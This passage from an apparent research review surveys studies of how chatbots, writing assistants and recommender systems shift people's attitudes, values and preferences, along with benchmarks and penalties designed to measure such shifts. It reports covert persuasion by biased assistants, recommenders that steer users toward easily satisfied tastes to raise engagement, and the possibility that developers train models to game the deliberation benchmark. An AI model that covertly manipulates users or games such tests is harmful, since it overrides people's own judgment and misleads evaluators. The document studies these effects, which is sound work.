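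An earlier experiment, *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), used a similar control for chatbots that had not been instructed to persuade anyone. It aimed to have 750 people discuss politics with a chatbot and 250 answer open-ended questions in writing. Seventeen people dropped out while talking to a chatbot, and two during the writing task. These dropouts are too few to matter much, but dropouts can bias this kind of comparison. If people who dislike what a chatbot tells them tend to leave, those who remain will seem easier to influence than the full group was.

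*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a longer trial by Soh and colleagues. Students, and later a national online sample, spent ten days reflecting on their careers, either in conversation with an AI agent or by answering a fixed series of questions in writing. Those who used the AI ended up less committed to their career plans than those who reflected alone. This is an induced shift relative to unaided reflection, measured over days instead of minutes. However, only those reflecting alone finished each activity by writing a short summary of its main themes, and putting conclusions in writing may strengthen people's commitment to them. Commitment to a career plan is also not a value in Schwartz's sense, although people may revise a plan because their values have changed.

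Even if everyone reflects alone first, an experiment needs some participants to keep reflecting alone while others use the AI. In *Reflecti-Mate* (2026), everyone wrote about a personal decision until they had nothing more to add, then continued with one of two AI agents. This shows what people added after an agent joined in, but not what they would have added without one. Nobody continued alone, and someone who has run out of ideas may have new ones after a few more minutes.

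### A persuasive chatbot, two weeks later

Teng and colleagues report a more lasting change than Rahman and colleagues did. Participants discussed four immoral acts, for five minutes each, with the chatbot that pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. After rating each of four other acts, they chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the 53 participants rated the acts again. Among those with ratings on both sides of the scale, the low ratings had risen further, from 4.4 right after the conversation to 4.7, and the high ones had fallen from 7.1 to 7.0.

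The study's main comparison doesn't account for regression to the mean. It measures change as a proportion of the first rating. In the persuasion condition, a change counts as positive if it follows the chatbot's direction, but in the control condition only increases count as positive. If the chatbot argues for a lower rating, a random drift from 8 to 7 counts as +0.125 in the persuasion condition but −0.125 in the control condition. Random drift towards the middle could therefore make the chatbot look persuasive even if it had no effect.

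A supplementary analysis deals with part of the problem. Teng and colleagues split the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below, and compared each set with the persuasion ratings that began on the same side. Over the five minutes of conversation, the persuasion ratings moved while the control ratings did not (p = 0.045 for the high ratings and p = 0.008 for the low ones). This is good evidence of an immediate effect. People might still repeat a rating because they remember giving it five minutes earlier, especially after a control conversation about pets. They had also not been thinking about the act during that conversation, so the comparison includes any effect of reconsidering it.

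The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Between the end of the conversation and the follow-up, the high control ratings also fell (p = 0.005), while the persuasion ratings held steady. Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's effect persisted and that the fall in the control ratings was regression to the mean. But that fall may have brought the control ratings down to the same level as the persuasion ratings. Suppose both sets begin at 7.5. The persuasion ratings drop to 7.0 at once and stay there, while the control ratings drift down to 7.0 within two weeks. At the follow-up, the chatbot would have made no difference, even though the persuasion ratings had held steady since the conversation.

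To settle whether the effect lasted, one would need to take persuasion and control ratings that began at the same level and compare their total change from the first rating to the follow-up. The supplementary analysis tests the two intervals separately and does not report this comparison. A lasting effect is possible, particularly for the low ratings, which moved much further, but the study provides stronger evidence for an immediate change in moral judgments than for one that lasted two weeks.

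Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, which the chatbot was not instructed to change. Right after the conversations, these ratings had moved slightly more in the chatbot's direction than the control ratings had. Two weeks later, the difference was no longer detectable. If the chatbot had changed a general priority, such as how much fairness matters, one might expect people to want different punishments too, although judging an act is different from wanting to punish it.

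### Writing assistants that favor one side

Experiments with biased writing assistants provide clearer evidence of steering because researchers can randomly assign people to assistants with opposite biases. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. An assistant based on the language model GPT-3 suggested continuations as participants typed. Some participants received suggestions in favor of social media, others received suggestions against it, and a control group wrote without an assistant.

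In a survey afterward, 45 percent of those with the favorable assistant agreed that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved people the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19). The two assisted groups ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart, although they had done the same task with the same tool. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because the experiment assigned assistants at random.

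Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions beforehand, because stating an opinion might have made them stick to it. With random assignment, researchers can estimate the average effect without a first measurement, but they can't see who changed. After the task, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had believed before it, and the assistants had shifted those answers too, by 14 percent of a standard deviation. If Ana's memory works the same way, asking her after the conversation what she used to think about strangers would partly hide the change.

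*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Some had an AI assistant that favored it, some wrote unaided, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing alone. On a five-point scale, the assistant's users ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the people who wrote unaided, and they also moved more than those who read the list. Arguments that appear while someone is writing may therefore have more influence than the same arguments in a list, which suggests that Rahman and colleagues' fixed text was not equivalent to a conversation containing the same arguments.

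Around 30 percent of the assistant's users accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. Seeing the suggestions may have been enough to shift them. But people who decline every suggestion are not a random sample of users, so they could have differed from the control group from the start.

In the second experiment, researchers recorded the attitudes of 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Participants with a biased assistant moved from their earlier attitudes towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not. Because the attitudes were recorded so early, participants were less likely to be sticking to an answer they had just given or to have been primed by the first survey. Dolan notes, however, that the experiments covered only the short term.

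### Chatbots compared with web search

A separate question is whether a chatbot influences people more than another source of information would. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, randomly assigned 1,147 people in the United Kingdom to research political questions with either a chatbot or a search engine. Each person researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy), and the other two served as a comparison within the same person.

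Researching a topic with either the chatbot or the search engine made people more likely to believe true statements about it and less likely to believe false ones, to nearly the same extent. It also raised their agreement with progressive statements about the topic relative to conservative ones, with an estimated effect of 0.23 in the statistical model. The difference in this effect between the chatbot and the search engine was only 0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.12 to 0.16.

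Using a chatbot thus clearly shifted people's views compared with not researching a topic, but the difference between using a chatbot and searching for oneself was close to zero. The first comparison supports the worry that people will change their views if they ask a chatbot about immigration, while the second is the relevant one for deciding whether to replace a search engine with a chatbot. The interval for the second comparison is fairly wide, with an upper end more than half the size of the effect of doing research at all. Equal averages also don't mean that each person would have reached the same view with either tool.

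In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed a chatbot to be persuasive or to agree with whatever its users already believed. They found no difference from the chatbot's ordinary behavior. Their main estimate measured how far people's beliefs in true and false statements moved apart. The persuasive chatbot argued for or against a statement at random, so if it made some people more confident in a false statement and others less, those changes would largely cancel in that estimate. The experiment shows that persuasive chatbots did not reduce political knowledge on average, but not that they failed to persuade, so it does not necessarily conflict with the results for writing assistants.

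Using a search engine is also becoming less like going without AI. Luettgau and colleagues point out that most search engines now offer AI features, such as summaries of the most relevant websites. If an experiment assigns Ana to search the web today, she may get an AI-written answer, and comparing her with a chatbot user would then partly compare one AI with another.

### Size and duration

The effects are mostly modest, though the published figures are not all directly comparable. For the high ratings, Teng and colleagues report an immediate effect of d = 0.735, far above the 0.2 that Jakesch and colleagues found, but the ratings fell by only 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. These ratings all began above 5, so their standard deviation is small, which makes d larger. Dividing the same fall by the spread of all the control ratings, both high and low, gives about 0.3. The same calculation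 for the low ratings, which rose by 1.25 points, gives nearly 1, but only about half of the participants had any low ratings.

Small samples can also exaggerate an effect. With 50 people in each of Rahman and colleagues' groups, a gap had to exceed about 0.26 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2 points, an estimate could pass that threshold only if chance had inflated it. Consistent results from three chatbots make it less likely that the effect was due to chance, but all three comparisons used the same control group, so an unusual control group would have affected them all.

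For comparison, Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that deliberately tried to change people's value priorities, for instance by having them give reasons for a particular value. The effects were small to medium, and the three chatbots had effects in a similar range without being told to promote any value. Even a shift too small to notice in one person could matter if many people use the same system. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out that one biased model could move a whole population's position on a policy.

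Little is known about how long such shifts last. In one of the longer trials, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Researchers assigned them personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, and asked whether they would turn to an AI or a human in various situations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tracked a similar preference for three weeks. Both are useful for studying reliance on AI, but a preference for one source of support over another is weak evidence of how people rank tradition against achievement.

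None of these trials followed people's values for months. Rahman and colleagues mention a 30-minute intervention that still affected people's values four weeks later, but it was designed to make people care more about others, and participants worked directly on that value. It is unknown whether daily conversations that never mention values would have a lasting effect. Their effects might add up, or they might fade each time, as most of the gap between AI users and the control group did in Rahman and colleagues' study.

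### Whether people notice

People are poor judges of whether an AI has influenced them. Most users of Jakesch and colleagues' assistants thought the suggestions were balanced. Of the users whose views probably already matched the suggestions, 34 percent said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. Only about 20 percent of those with opposing views said so, although they had the most room to move towards the assistant's side.

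In the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, telling people about the assistant's bias, either before they wrote or immediately afterward, did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. Knowing that a tool is biased may therefore not be enough to protect someone from its influence. Part of the reason could be that people who know the suggestions lean one way still don't know which of their own thoughts the suggestions prompted.

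The evidence for conversational chatbots is less direct. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the persuasion because they rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. But people can like a chatbot and find it convincing while knowing that it is arguing for a side. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people's ratings of their chatbot did not reliably predict how far their values moved, so a company's survey of user trust and satisfaction would probably have missed the shift. Neither study asked people whether they thought their views had changed and compared the answers with their scores, which would be a better test of awareness.

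### Evidence about values

Most of these experiments, including Teng and colleagues', measured attitudes. Rahman and colleagues measured value priorities. They describe the result as a change in which values were active during a judgment, not in a person's underlying hierarchy of values. That interpretation fits how quickly the effect shrank, because a change in the hierarchy should still show up in the next dilemma, a few minutes later.

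There is good evidence that AI can change attitudes, and that a conversation can briefly change how people score on a values questionnaire. These experiments neither show nor rule out that AI changes people's lasting values, because no study has yet combined a values questionnaire, a group that reflects unaided for the same time and a follow-up after several months. Measuring the same participants' attitudes would also show whether their views on several issues change before their values do, or without any change in values.

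A temporary shift can still have lasting consequences if people make decisions during it. If Ana's concern for strangers had returned to its old level by the next morning, she would still be making a monthly donation. An AI that tries to learn people's values by talking to them faces a similar risk. Rahman and colleagues warn that a profile taken immediately after a conversation may partly reflect what the conversation made prominent, and suggest measuring values beforehand, by a separate method or after a delay. If Ana's AI skipped those precautions and acted on what she told it that evening, it could keep serving a priority she held for less than an hour.

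## Judging AI influence against public deliberation

A controlled experiment can show how far an AI moved people's views, but not whether the movement was good or bad. One way to judge that is to compare the AI's influence with that of a process many people already trust. In *DeliberationBench* (March 2026), Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx used deliberative polls for this comparison. In these polls, a random sample of the public studies and discusses policy questions before giving its opinion. They tested whether chatbots move people's attitudes in the same direction as the polls.

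### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. A deliberative poll is meant to show what people would say about a question if they had the time and information to consider it properly. Ordinary polls often record what people say about questions they have barely considered.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, a 2019 poll. A random sample of 526 registered voters first rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). They received briefing materials, checked by experts with opposing views, that gave the best arguments for and against each proposal. Over a long weekend in Dallas, they discussed the proposals in groups of about 13, led by moderators trained to hide their own opinions, and put questions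 to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Then they rated the proposals again in a confidential questionnaire. The groups did not vote or try to reach agreement, so participants had less reason to follow the majority.

One proposal was to let fewer refugees resettle in the United States. Average support fell from 7.05 to 4.72 among Republicans and from 3.30 to 2.39 among Democrats, which narrowed the gap between the parties from 3.75 points to 2.33. A control group of 844 people answered the questionnaires without the briefing or the discussions, and their views changed very little.

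### Why use it as a standard

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, use "full-consideration attitude" to mean the attitude a person would hold after unlimited information and reflection. They think this attitude best fits her values and interests, and argue that weighing the arguments with an open mind should bring her closer to it. The idea is much like Firth's ideal observer or Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, except that researchers can organize a weekend of deliberation and measure the attitudes that result.

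Hewitt and colleagues give three reasons for using deliberative polls as a benchmark. People who disagree about a wealth tax can still agree that such a poll is a fair way to change minds about it, so nobody has to decide in advance which way opinion should move. Participants also learn facts and hear from people they disagree with. Finally, those who change their minds do so mainly because they have come across reasons they accept.

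The same team (Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt) states the standard more exactly in an essay about the benchmark, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* They say an AI should influence a user's views much as a deliberative poll on the same topic would have. They acknowledge that this assumes deliberative polls change people's views mostly through good influences, such as new information, reflection and discussion.

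### Six chatbots and 65 proposals

The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four polls held between 2019 and 2023. Three are from the America in One Room series and cover taxes, benefits, climate and energy, and voting. The fourth, Meta's 2023 Community Forum, was about how AI chatbots should behave. One proposal would give every adult $1,000 a month, and another would let people use chatbots for romantic relationships if they know they are talking to a chatbot.

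Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of twelve topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the policy proposals on their topic before and after a conversation. Three quarters were asked to explore their own views on the topic with the chatbot, while the control group chatted with it about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. In them, the models had no instruction to persuade, only to keep their names and makers secret so that participants' opinions of a brand would not affect the results.

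Ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on proposals about US policy and 1.30 on those about chatbots, counting movement in either direction. Some of this is ordinary variation in people's answers, but the policy conversations moved views significantly more than the travel chats.

The researchers compared the average change in support for each proposal after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain more support, or lose less, in the conversations than other proposals did. If the two sets of changes were unrelated, chance would produce an association this strong about 2 percent of the time for US policy (p = 0.02) and 1 percent for chatbot policy (p = 0.01).

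The standard deviation of the ratings, which measures how far apart people's views were, rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The partisan gap, meaning the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican, had narrowed in the polls but not after the conversations.

| Result | After discussing policy with an AI | Comparison with the travel group | In the original polls |
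|---|---|---|---|
| Association with the polls' shifts, US policy | Positive (p = 0.02) | No significant association in the travel group (p = 0.46) | – |
| Association with the polls' shifts, chatbot policy | Positive (p = 0.01) | No significant association in the travel group (p = 0.26) | – |
| Change in standard deviation | +0.11 for US policy, +0.10 for chatbot policy (p < 0.01) | Difference not significant (p = 0.07) | −0.13 |
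| Change in partisan gap | +0.03 (p = 0.71) | None reported | −0.31 (p = 0.02) |

The travel control group supports these results less firmly than it may seem to. Hewitt and colleagues tested for an association with the polls in each group separately, which does not show whether the association was stronger in one group than in the other. The travel group also had only about 85 people per topic, compared with 255 in the other group, so its averages were roughly 1.7 times as noisy and the same association would have been harder to detect. The rise in spread is also uncertain, because it was not clearly larger than the change in the travel group.

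The six models moved people in much the same way, although participants rated GPT-5 below other models on most measures of how accurate, compelling and enjoyable it was. Kroner Dale and colleagues find the similarity encouraging. However, only about 43 people discussed policy with each model on each topic, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences between models. The models would also have similar effects if they shared a bias.

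### The same direction by a different route

A chatbot can match the polls on this test and still push people the opposite way on some questions. Suppose a poll changes average support for three proposals by −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and a chatbot changes it by +0.5, +1 and +1.5. The correlation is perfect because the chatbot's figure is always one point higher, even though the poll lowered support for the first proposal and the chatbot raised it. A chatbot that moved everyone three times as far as the polls did would also get a perfect correlation.

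Averages also don't show who changed their minds. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Beyond Polarization*, using two of Meta's forums, including the 2023 forum that the benchmark uses. For every pair of participants, they checked whether the one who had favored a proposal more strongly still did afterward. On a typical question in the 2023 forum, about 34 percent of pairs had swapped places after deliberating, compared with about 31 percent in a control group that only answered the surveys. Deliberation therefore changed participants' relative order somewhat more than answering twice did, even where the average and the spread barely moved. The published comparison for the chatbots covers averages, spread and the partisan gap, so it doesn't show whether chatbots reorder people in a similar way.

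The standard is about what a poll would have done to each user, so a chatbot that reversed the change in each person would fail it even if it matched the poll's averages. But Hewitt and colleagues found that the association held within groups defined by party and by initial attitude, which makes a large-scale reversal less likely.

Chatbots may also change minds by different means than deliberation does. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) reports a national experiment in Tanzania in which some people watched informational videos about the country's natural gas, while others watched the same videos and then deliberated for two days. Both groups learned about the same amount, but only those who deliberated changed their opinions detectably. If a chatbot changes people's views mainly by giving them facts, it is using a method that had no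 detectable effect on opinions in that experiment.

The rise in spread may be a sign of such a difference. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots are more inclined than people with opposing political views to tell users what they want to hear. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* offers some indirect support. When participants argued for their own side against an AI that took the other, their views moved towards the AI's, and opinion polarization fell further than among people who wrote an essay without an AI (d = 0.43). Whether a chatbot polarizes people may therefore depend on how much it disagrees with them.

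### Ten minutes of solitary thought

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the match with the polls comes from discussing the issue rather than from thinking about it independently. The travel chat can't establish this because it controls for using a chatbot but not for thinking about policy.

Someone who thinks alone for ten minutes about the proposal to give every adult $1,000 a month might start to wonder what it would cost, and become less keen. If most people would react that way, support would fall whether they took part in a poll, talked to a chatbot or thought about it alone. The chatbot's effect would then match the poll's simply because both gave people a reason to think. Solitary thought could also explain why attitudes became more spread out, since the mere thought effect makes attitudes more extreme.

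*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* includes the kind of control group missing here, in which people wrote about the policy on their own. Among its 1,173 participants, those who reflected with an AI changed their opinions before the group discussion, while those who wrote alone or watched an unrelated video changed theirs only after it. This suggests that a few minutes of solitary reflection may change opinions less than a conversation with an AI, which supports the conclusion drawn from the travel chat. But the study covered three policies, and its AI had detailed instructions to guide reflection without taking sides. The study doesn't show whether solitary thought would have matched the polls across 65 proposals.

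### Whether the polls themselves are reliable

A poll's before-and-after change may include changes that would have happened without deliberation. The 2019 control group suggests that this is not a serious problem for average opinions or the partisan gap, but it may be one for the spread of opinions. In the 2023 forum, Goyal and colleagues found that the variance of answers (the square of the standard deviation) typically fell by 9.3 percent among people who deliberated and by 5.8 percent among people who only took the surveys. In the 2022 forum, it fell by 4.0 percent with deliberation and by 6.8 percent without. Some of the polls' 0.13 reduction in standard deviation may therefore have come from asking people the same questions twice.

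How much of the change comes from the discussions also depends on the issue. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues ran an experiment inside a poll of 133 people in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Half of the groups first discussed whether towns should share tax revenue, and the other half first discussed the local airport. After this first session, those who had discussed revenue sharing had moved 0.31 points away from local control, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the others had hardly moved. On the airport, both halves had shifted somewhat, with no significant difference between them. Most of the change on the airport seems to have happened before the weekend of discussions began, when participants had the briefing materials and could talk to friends and family. A benchmark that uses the total change counts those casual conversations as deliberation.

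*Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) compared eight polls about electricity supply in and around Texas, which helps show whether people would reach the same views with a different sample, briefing and set of experts. More than 200 experts took part, most of them at only one poll. Three of the polls used nearly the same questions, and no question showed a significant rise in one and a significant fall in another. Support for building fossil fuel plants, for example, rose in all three, by 0.18, 0.09 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The direction of change was largely consistent but its size varied, which is a reason to compare chatbots with polls on direction only.

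These results may not carry over to the benchmark's topics. Few people have firm views about electricity supply, fewer than 10 percent of those the organizers tried to reach took part, and the polls had no control groups. The results also differed between polls on deregulation. In the first three polls, deregulation hardly came up, and participants moved against it. By the later polls, it had become a public controversy and part of the agenda, and support rose in some and fell in others.

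Comparing deliberative polls with each other would not reveal a bias they all share. *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) found that participants tend to move towards cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist values, though its sample was small and left out questions on which opinion had not changed. Good information may favor those values, or the people who write the briefings and choose the experts may lean towards them. If those people do, a chatbot with the same leaning would score well on the benchmark because of it.

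There is better evidence against bias arising within the discussion groups. *Deliberative Distortions?* covers 21 polls and 2,601 group-issue pairs. Groups did not routinely become more extreme or move towards the views of their male, richer or better-educated members, and their members' views converged only slightly. In Tanzania, where participants and moderators were randomly assigned to groups, the moderators' own opinions had no detectable effect. But every group in a poll receives the same briefing, so comparing groups can't reveal whether that briefing is slanted.

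### A warning signal

Hewitt and colleagues accept many of these points. They note that someone has to decide what goes into a briefing and that no process is free of bias. They also expect old polls to go out of date, so they left out immigration, where the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Kroner Dale and colleagues add that they have to assume a different random sample would not have changed its mind in a dramatically different way. The Texas polls give that assumption some support.

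They mainly reply that they intend the benchmark as a warning signal, and they don't regard a perfect correlation as ideal. A zero correlation, and especially a negative one, would be a reason to investigate, as would unusual results for a particular group of users. An AI might depart from the polls because it has better information, so they would examine large differences case by case and be most suspicious of those that benefit the company behind the model.

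They also say that developers should not train models to score well on it. Because the polls' results are public, a developer could raise a chatbot's score by training it to talk users into agreeing with those results, even if the users never weighed an argument.

Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, which the benchmark could miss even when used as a warning. They want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model leads people to believe true information and whether it represents different viewpoints fairly. Because running a new experiment for every model would be expensive, they plan to screen models with simulated users and recruit people only when a result looks abnormal.

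## Estimating the preference shifts that recommender systems cause

Simulated users can also show how a system might change people before anyone deploys it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed a way to do this for recommender systems. The company behind a feed knows what it showed people and what they clicked on, but not what they wanted, how their wants were changing, or how those wants would have changed with a different feed. In the examples of Bob and Derek, from a paper Carroll led two years later, the AI had all of this information from the start.

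Many companies now train recommenders to maximize long-term engagement, which creates an incentive to shift people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. A taste may be easier to satisfy because more content exists for it or because people who have it click more reliably.

### From clicks back to preferences

Carroll and colleagues represent a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item of content as another list, x, of the same length. An item's value to the person is the dot product x · uₜ, which is high if the item has features she currently likes. At each step, the recommender shows her a selection of items, called a slate, and she picks one.

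Her pick depends both on her preferences and on what was in the slate. To separate the two, Carroll and colleagues assume a rule for how people choose:

P(picks x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β × value of x).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how reliably Ana picks what she values most. Suppose her feed contains articles about family life, which she values at 1, and articles about famine, which she values at 0. With β = 1 and equal numbers of each, she picks a family article 73 percent of the time. If nine tenths of the articles are about famine, she picks a famine article 77 percent of the time, although her preferences are the same. Someone who only counted clicks would conclude that she had become much more interested in famine.

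The rule corrects for this only if β is right. If β were really 4, the same 77 percent would mean that she valued family articles just 0.25 more than famine articles. In this example, more clicks would not help determine which figure is correct, because only the product of β and the value affects what she picks.

Carroll and colleagues then train a neural network on records of past slates and picks. The network uses all of a person's slates and picks so far to estimate her next preferences as a probability distribution. The choice rule uses this estimate to predict what she will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network until these predictions fit people's actual picks. The records don't include anyone's preferences, but learning how preferences change helps the network predict the picks.

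### One person with two feeds

To estimate what a new recommender would do to Ana, the designers would repeat four steps:

1. The network estimates her current preferences from her history.
2. The new recommender chooses a slate.
3. The choice rule gives each item a probability, and the computer draws one item as her simulated pick.
4. The computer adds the slate and the pick to her history.

Since the picks are partly random, the designers would run many such futures and average them.

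If Ana has used the old feed for years, it may already have changed the preferences that these futures start from. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second procedure, which uses her later picks to estimate her preferences when she joined, then simulates her from that point with a different recommender. This estimates V(b) for one person, where the baseline b is a feed chosen by the designers.

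The second procedure recovers Ana's early preferences but not the rest of her state of mind, such as what she expected the feed to show her, which could also affect how she changed. Researchers also can't check the result directly against real records, because those contain only the course she actually took.

### Random recommendations as a stand-in for natural change

Carroll and colleagues did not try to define which changes in preferences are good. Instead, they named some courses of change that they considered unlikely to cause much trouble, which they call "safe shifts", and measured how far a recommender leads people away from them:

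D = Σ E[ xₜ · uₜ(new) − xₜ · uₜ(safe) ].

In this formula, xₜ is the item a person picks at step t under the new recommender, uₜ(new) is her preferences at that step, and uₜ(safe) is the preferences she would have had on the safe course. E is the average over possible futures, and the sum is over all steps. Suppose a recommender turns Ana into a keen viewer of celebrity gossip. The clips she picks are worth 0.9 to her at each step, but would have been worth 0.1 to her on the safe course. Over ten steps, D = 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8.

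Unlike an ordinary distance, this measure is negative if the person would have liked her picks even more on the safe course, and it can be zero when her preferences have changed in ways that don't affect how much she likes those picks. It mainly detects cases where a recommender has led people to like what it gives them.

The simplest choice is to treat no change at all as safe, which makes uₜ(safe) the person's initial preferences. A system designed only to keep preferences close to the initial ones would lock them in, so Carroll and colleagues add natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes in a person who could see and take in all the available content and was free to direct her own development. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues instead use the shifts of someone who receives random recommendations.

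A random recommender doesn't respond to what Ana clicks, so it can't gradually steer her preferences. It also gives her a fair impression of what content exists, whereas a feed full of gossip might lead her to expect little else. However, if the pool it draws from is unbalanced, its selection will be too. Carroll and colleagues present the random recommender as an approximation to having no recommender, and they accept that their measure will flag some harmless changes. For example, if a feed introduced Ana to jazz and she came to love it, her new taste would add to D.

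### The simulated experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences. They placed preferences and content on a circle, where an item's value to a user depends on the angle between the item and the user's preferences. All the users started near 130 degrees, and the content was spread evenly around the circle.

The simulated users' preferences changed according to a model adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. At each step, users shifted towards preferences they expected their feed to satisfy. They also overestimated how much their next feed would resemble the current one. If two thirds of a slate was of one type and one third of another, they expected the first type to make up eight ninths of later slates.

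Users chose most reliably when their preferences were near 270 degrees, where β was 4. Reliability had a lower peak near 80 degrees, where β was 1. Since reliable choosers are easier to serve, a recommender could get more engagement by moving people to 270 degrees. With random recommendations, users' preferences stayed fairly spread out but drifted towards 80 degrees, which was closer to where they had started.

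Carroll and colleagues compared a short-horizon recommender, which maximizes engagement at the current step, with a long-horizon one, which plans ahead. They also trained a penalized version of each. If E is engagement, I is the value of the same picks by the users' initial preferences, and N is their value by the natural preferences, then subtracting a third of each distance from engagement gives

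E − (E − I)/3 − (E − N)/3 = (E + I + N)/3.

Penalizing the shifts is therefore the same as maximizing the total of the three scores.

| Recommender | Engagement (E) | Value by initial preferences (I) | Value by natural preferences (N) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-horizon, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
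| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users to the far side of the circle. Their picks were worth 7.49 by the preferences they developed along the way, but −1.09 by the preferences they would have had with random recommendations, so D was 8.58. The short-horizon recommender, which could not plan ahead, pushed users in the same direction but less strongly, with a D of 3.70.

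The penalized long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both safe courses. Its D was 0.71 from natural preferences and −0.93 from initial preferences. The second value is negative because users would have liked the picks even more with their initial preferences than they did with their changed ones. The penalized version got about 30 percent less engagement than the unpenalized version, but only 0.43 points less than the ordinary short-horizon recommender.

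The penalized version's total is much better, 16.05 against 6.33, but Carroll and colleagues trained it to maximize that total, so the gap is less impressive than it looks. The result shows that a recommender can learn to avoid these shifts while keeping most of its engagement, but not that the total is the right measure of what is good for users.

### How well the estimates held up

The scores in the table come from simulated users whose preferences were known exactly, as was the way those preferences changed. A company would have only the learned model. Carroll and colleagues trained theirs on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each, and it predicted preferences about as well as a calculation that used the true process. It also predicted well how the preferences of 1,000 users would drift under random recommendations, though no recommender in its training data had made only random recommendations.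 But in about half of the training histories, the recommender had shown the full mix of content 80 percent of the time, so the random baseline was fairly close to what the model was trained on.

The model was less accurate for the unpenalized long-horizon recommender. It estimated engagement at 5.58 and the value by natural preferences at 2.05, which implies a D of 3.53. The true D was 8.58, so the model underestimated the shift by more than half. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, with an estimated total of 14.87 for the penalized version and 8.91 for the unpenalized one. Designers could have used it to choose the safer recommender, but its estimates would have made the unpenalized one seem safer than it was.

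The choice rule is another weak point. When Carroll and colleagues gave the model a somewhat mistaken rule, its estimates remained useful, but a larger mistake made them worse. The mistaken rule also led to poorer predictions of clicks, so researchers with real data could partly check their choice rule by comparing how well several rules predict clicks. However, two different estimates of someone's preferences can predict the same clicks, so accurate prediction doesn't prove that the estimated preferences are right.

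All the users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a recommender that planned ahead would do better by changing users' preferences. They note that this may not hold on every real platform. They also expect real people's preferences to depend on beliefs about the world, which would take much more varied data to learn. The simulated users had to pick something from every slate and could never close the app. Even if the method worked on real people, it would measure the preferences that explain a person's next click, which may be poor evidence of her values.

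### Tracking preferences in real records

Later work has tracked preferences in real data, but mostly without isolating the recommender's effect on them. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) trained a model to track readers' changing tastes in a book dataset. One reader's interest in children's books dropped sharply, which a child growing up could explain as well as a recommender could. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that this work deals mainly with shifts from external causes, not necessarily those caused by recommendations.

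In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) used Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to study how hard it was for users to change their preferences. The measure, Barrier-to-Exit, addresses a worry that companies profit from keeping people predictable. Rystrøm warns about sample bias and about whether the measure captures what it is meant to. The study also has no comparison group of similar readers who bought books without Amazon's recommendations, so a rising barrier could have other causes.

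### A random feed on a live platform

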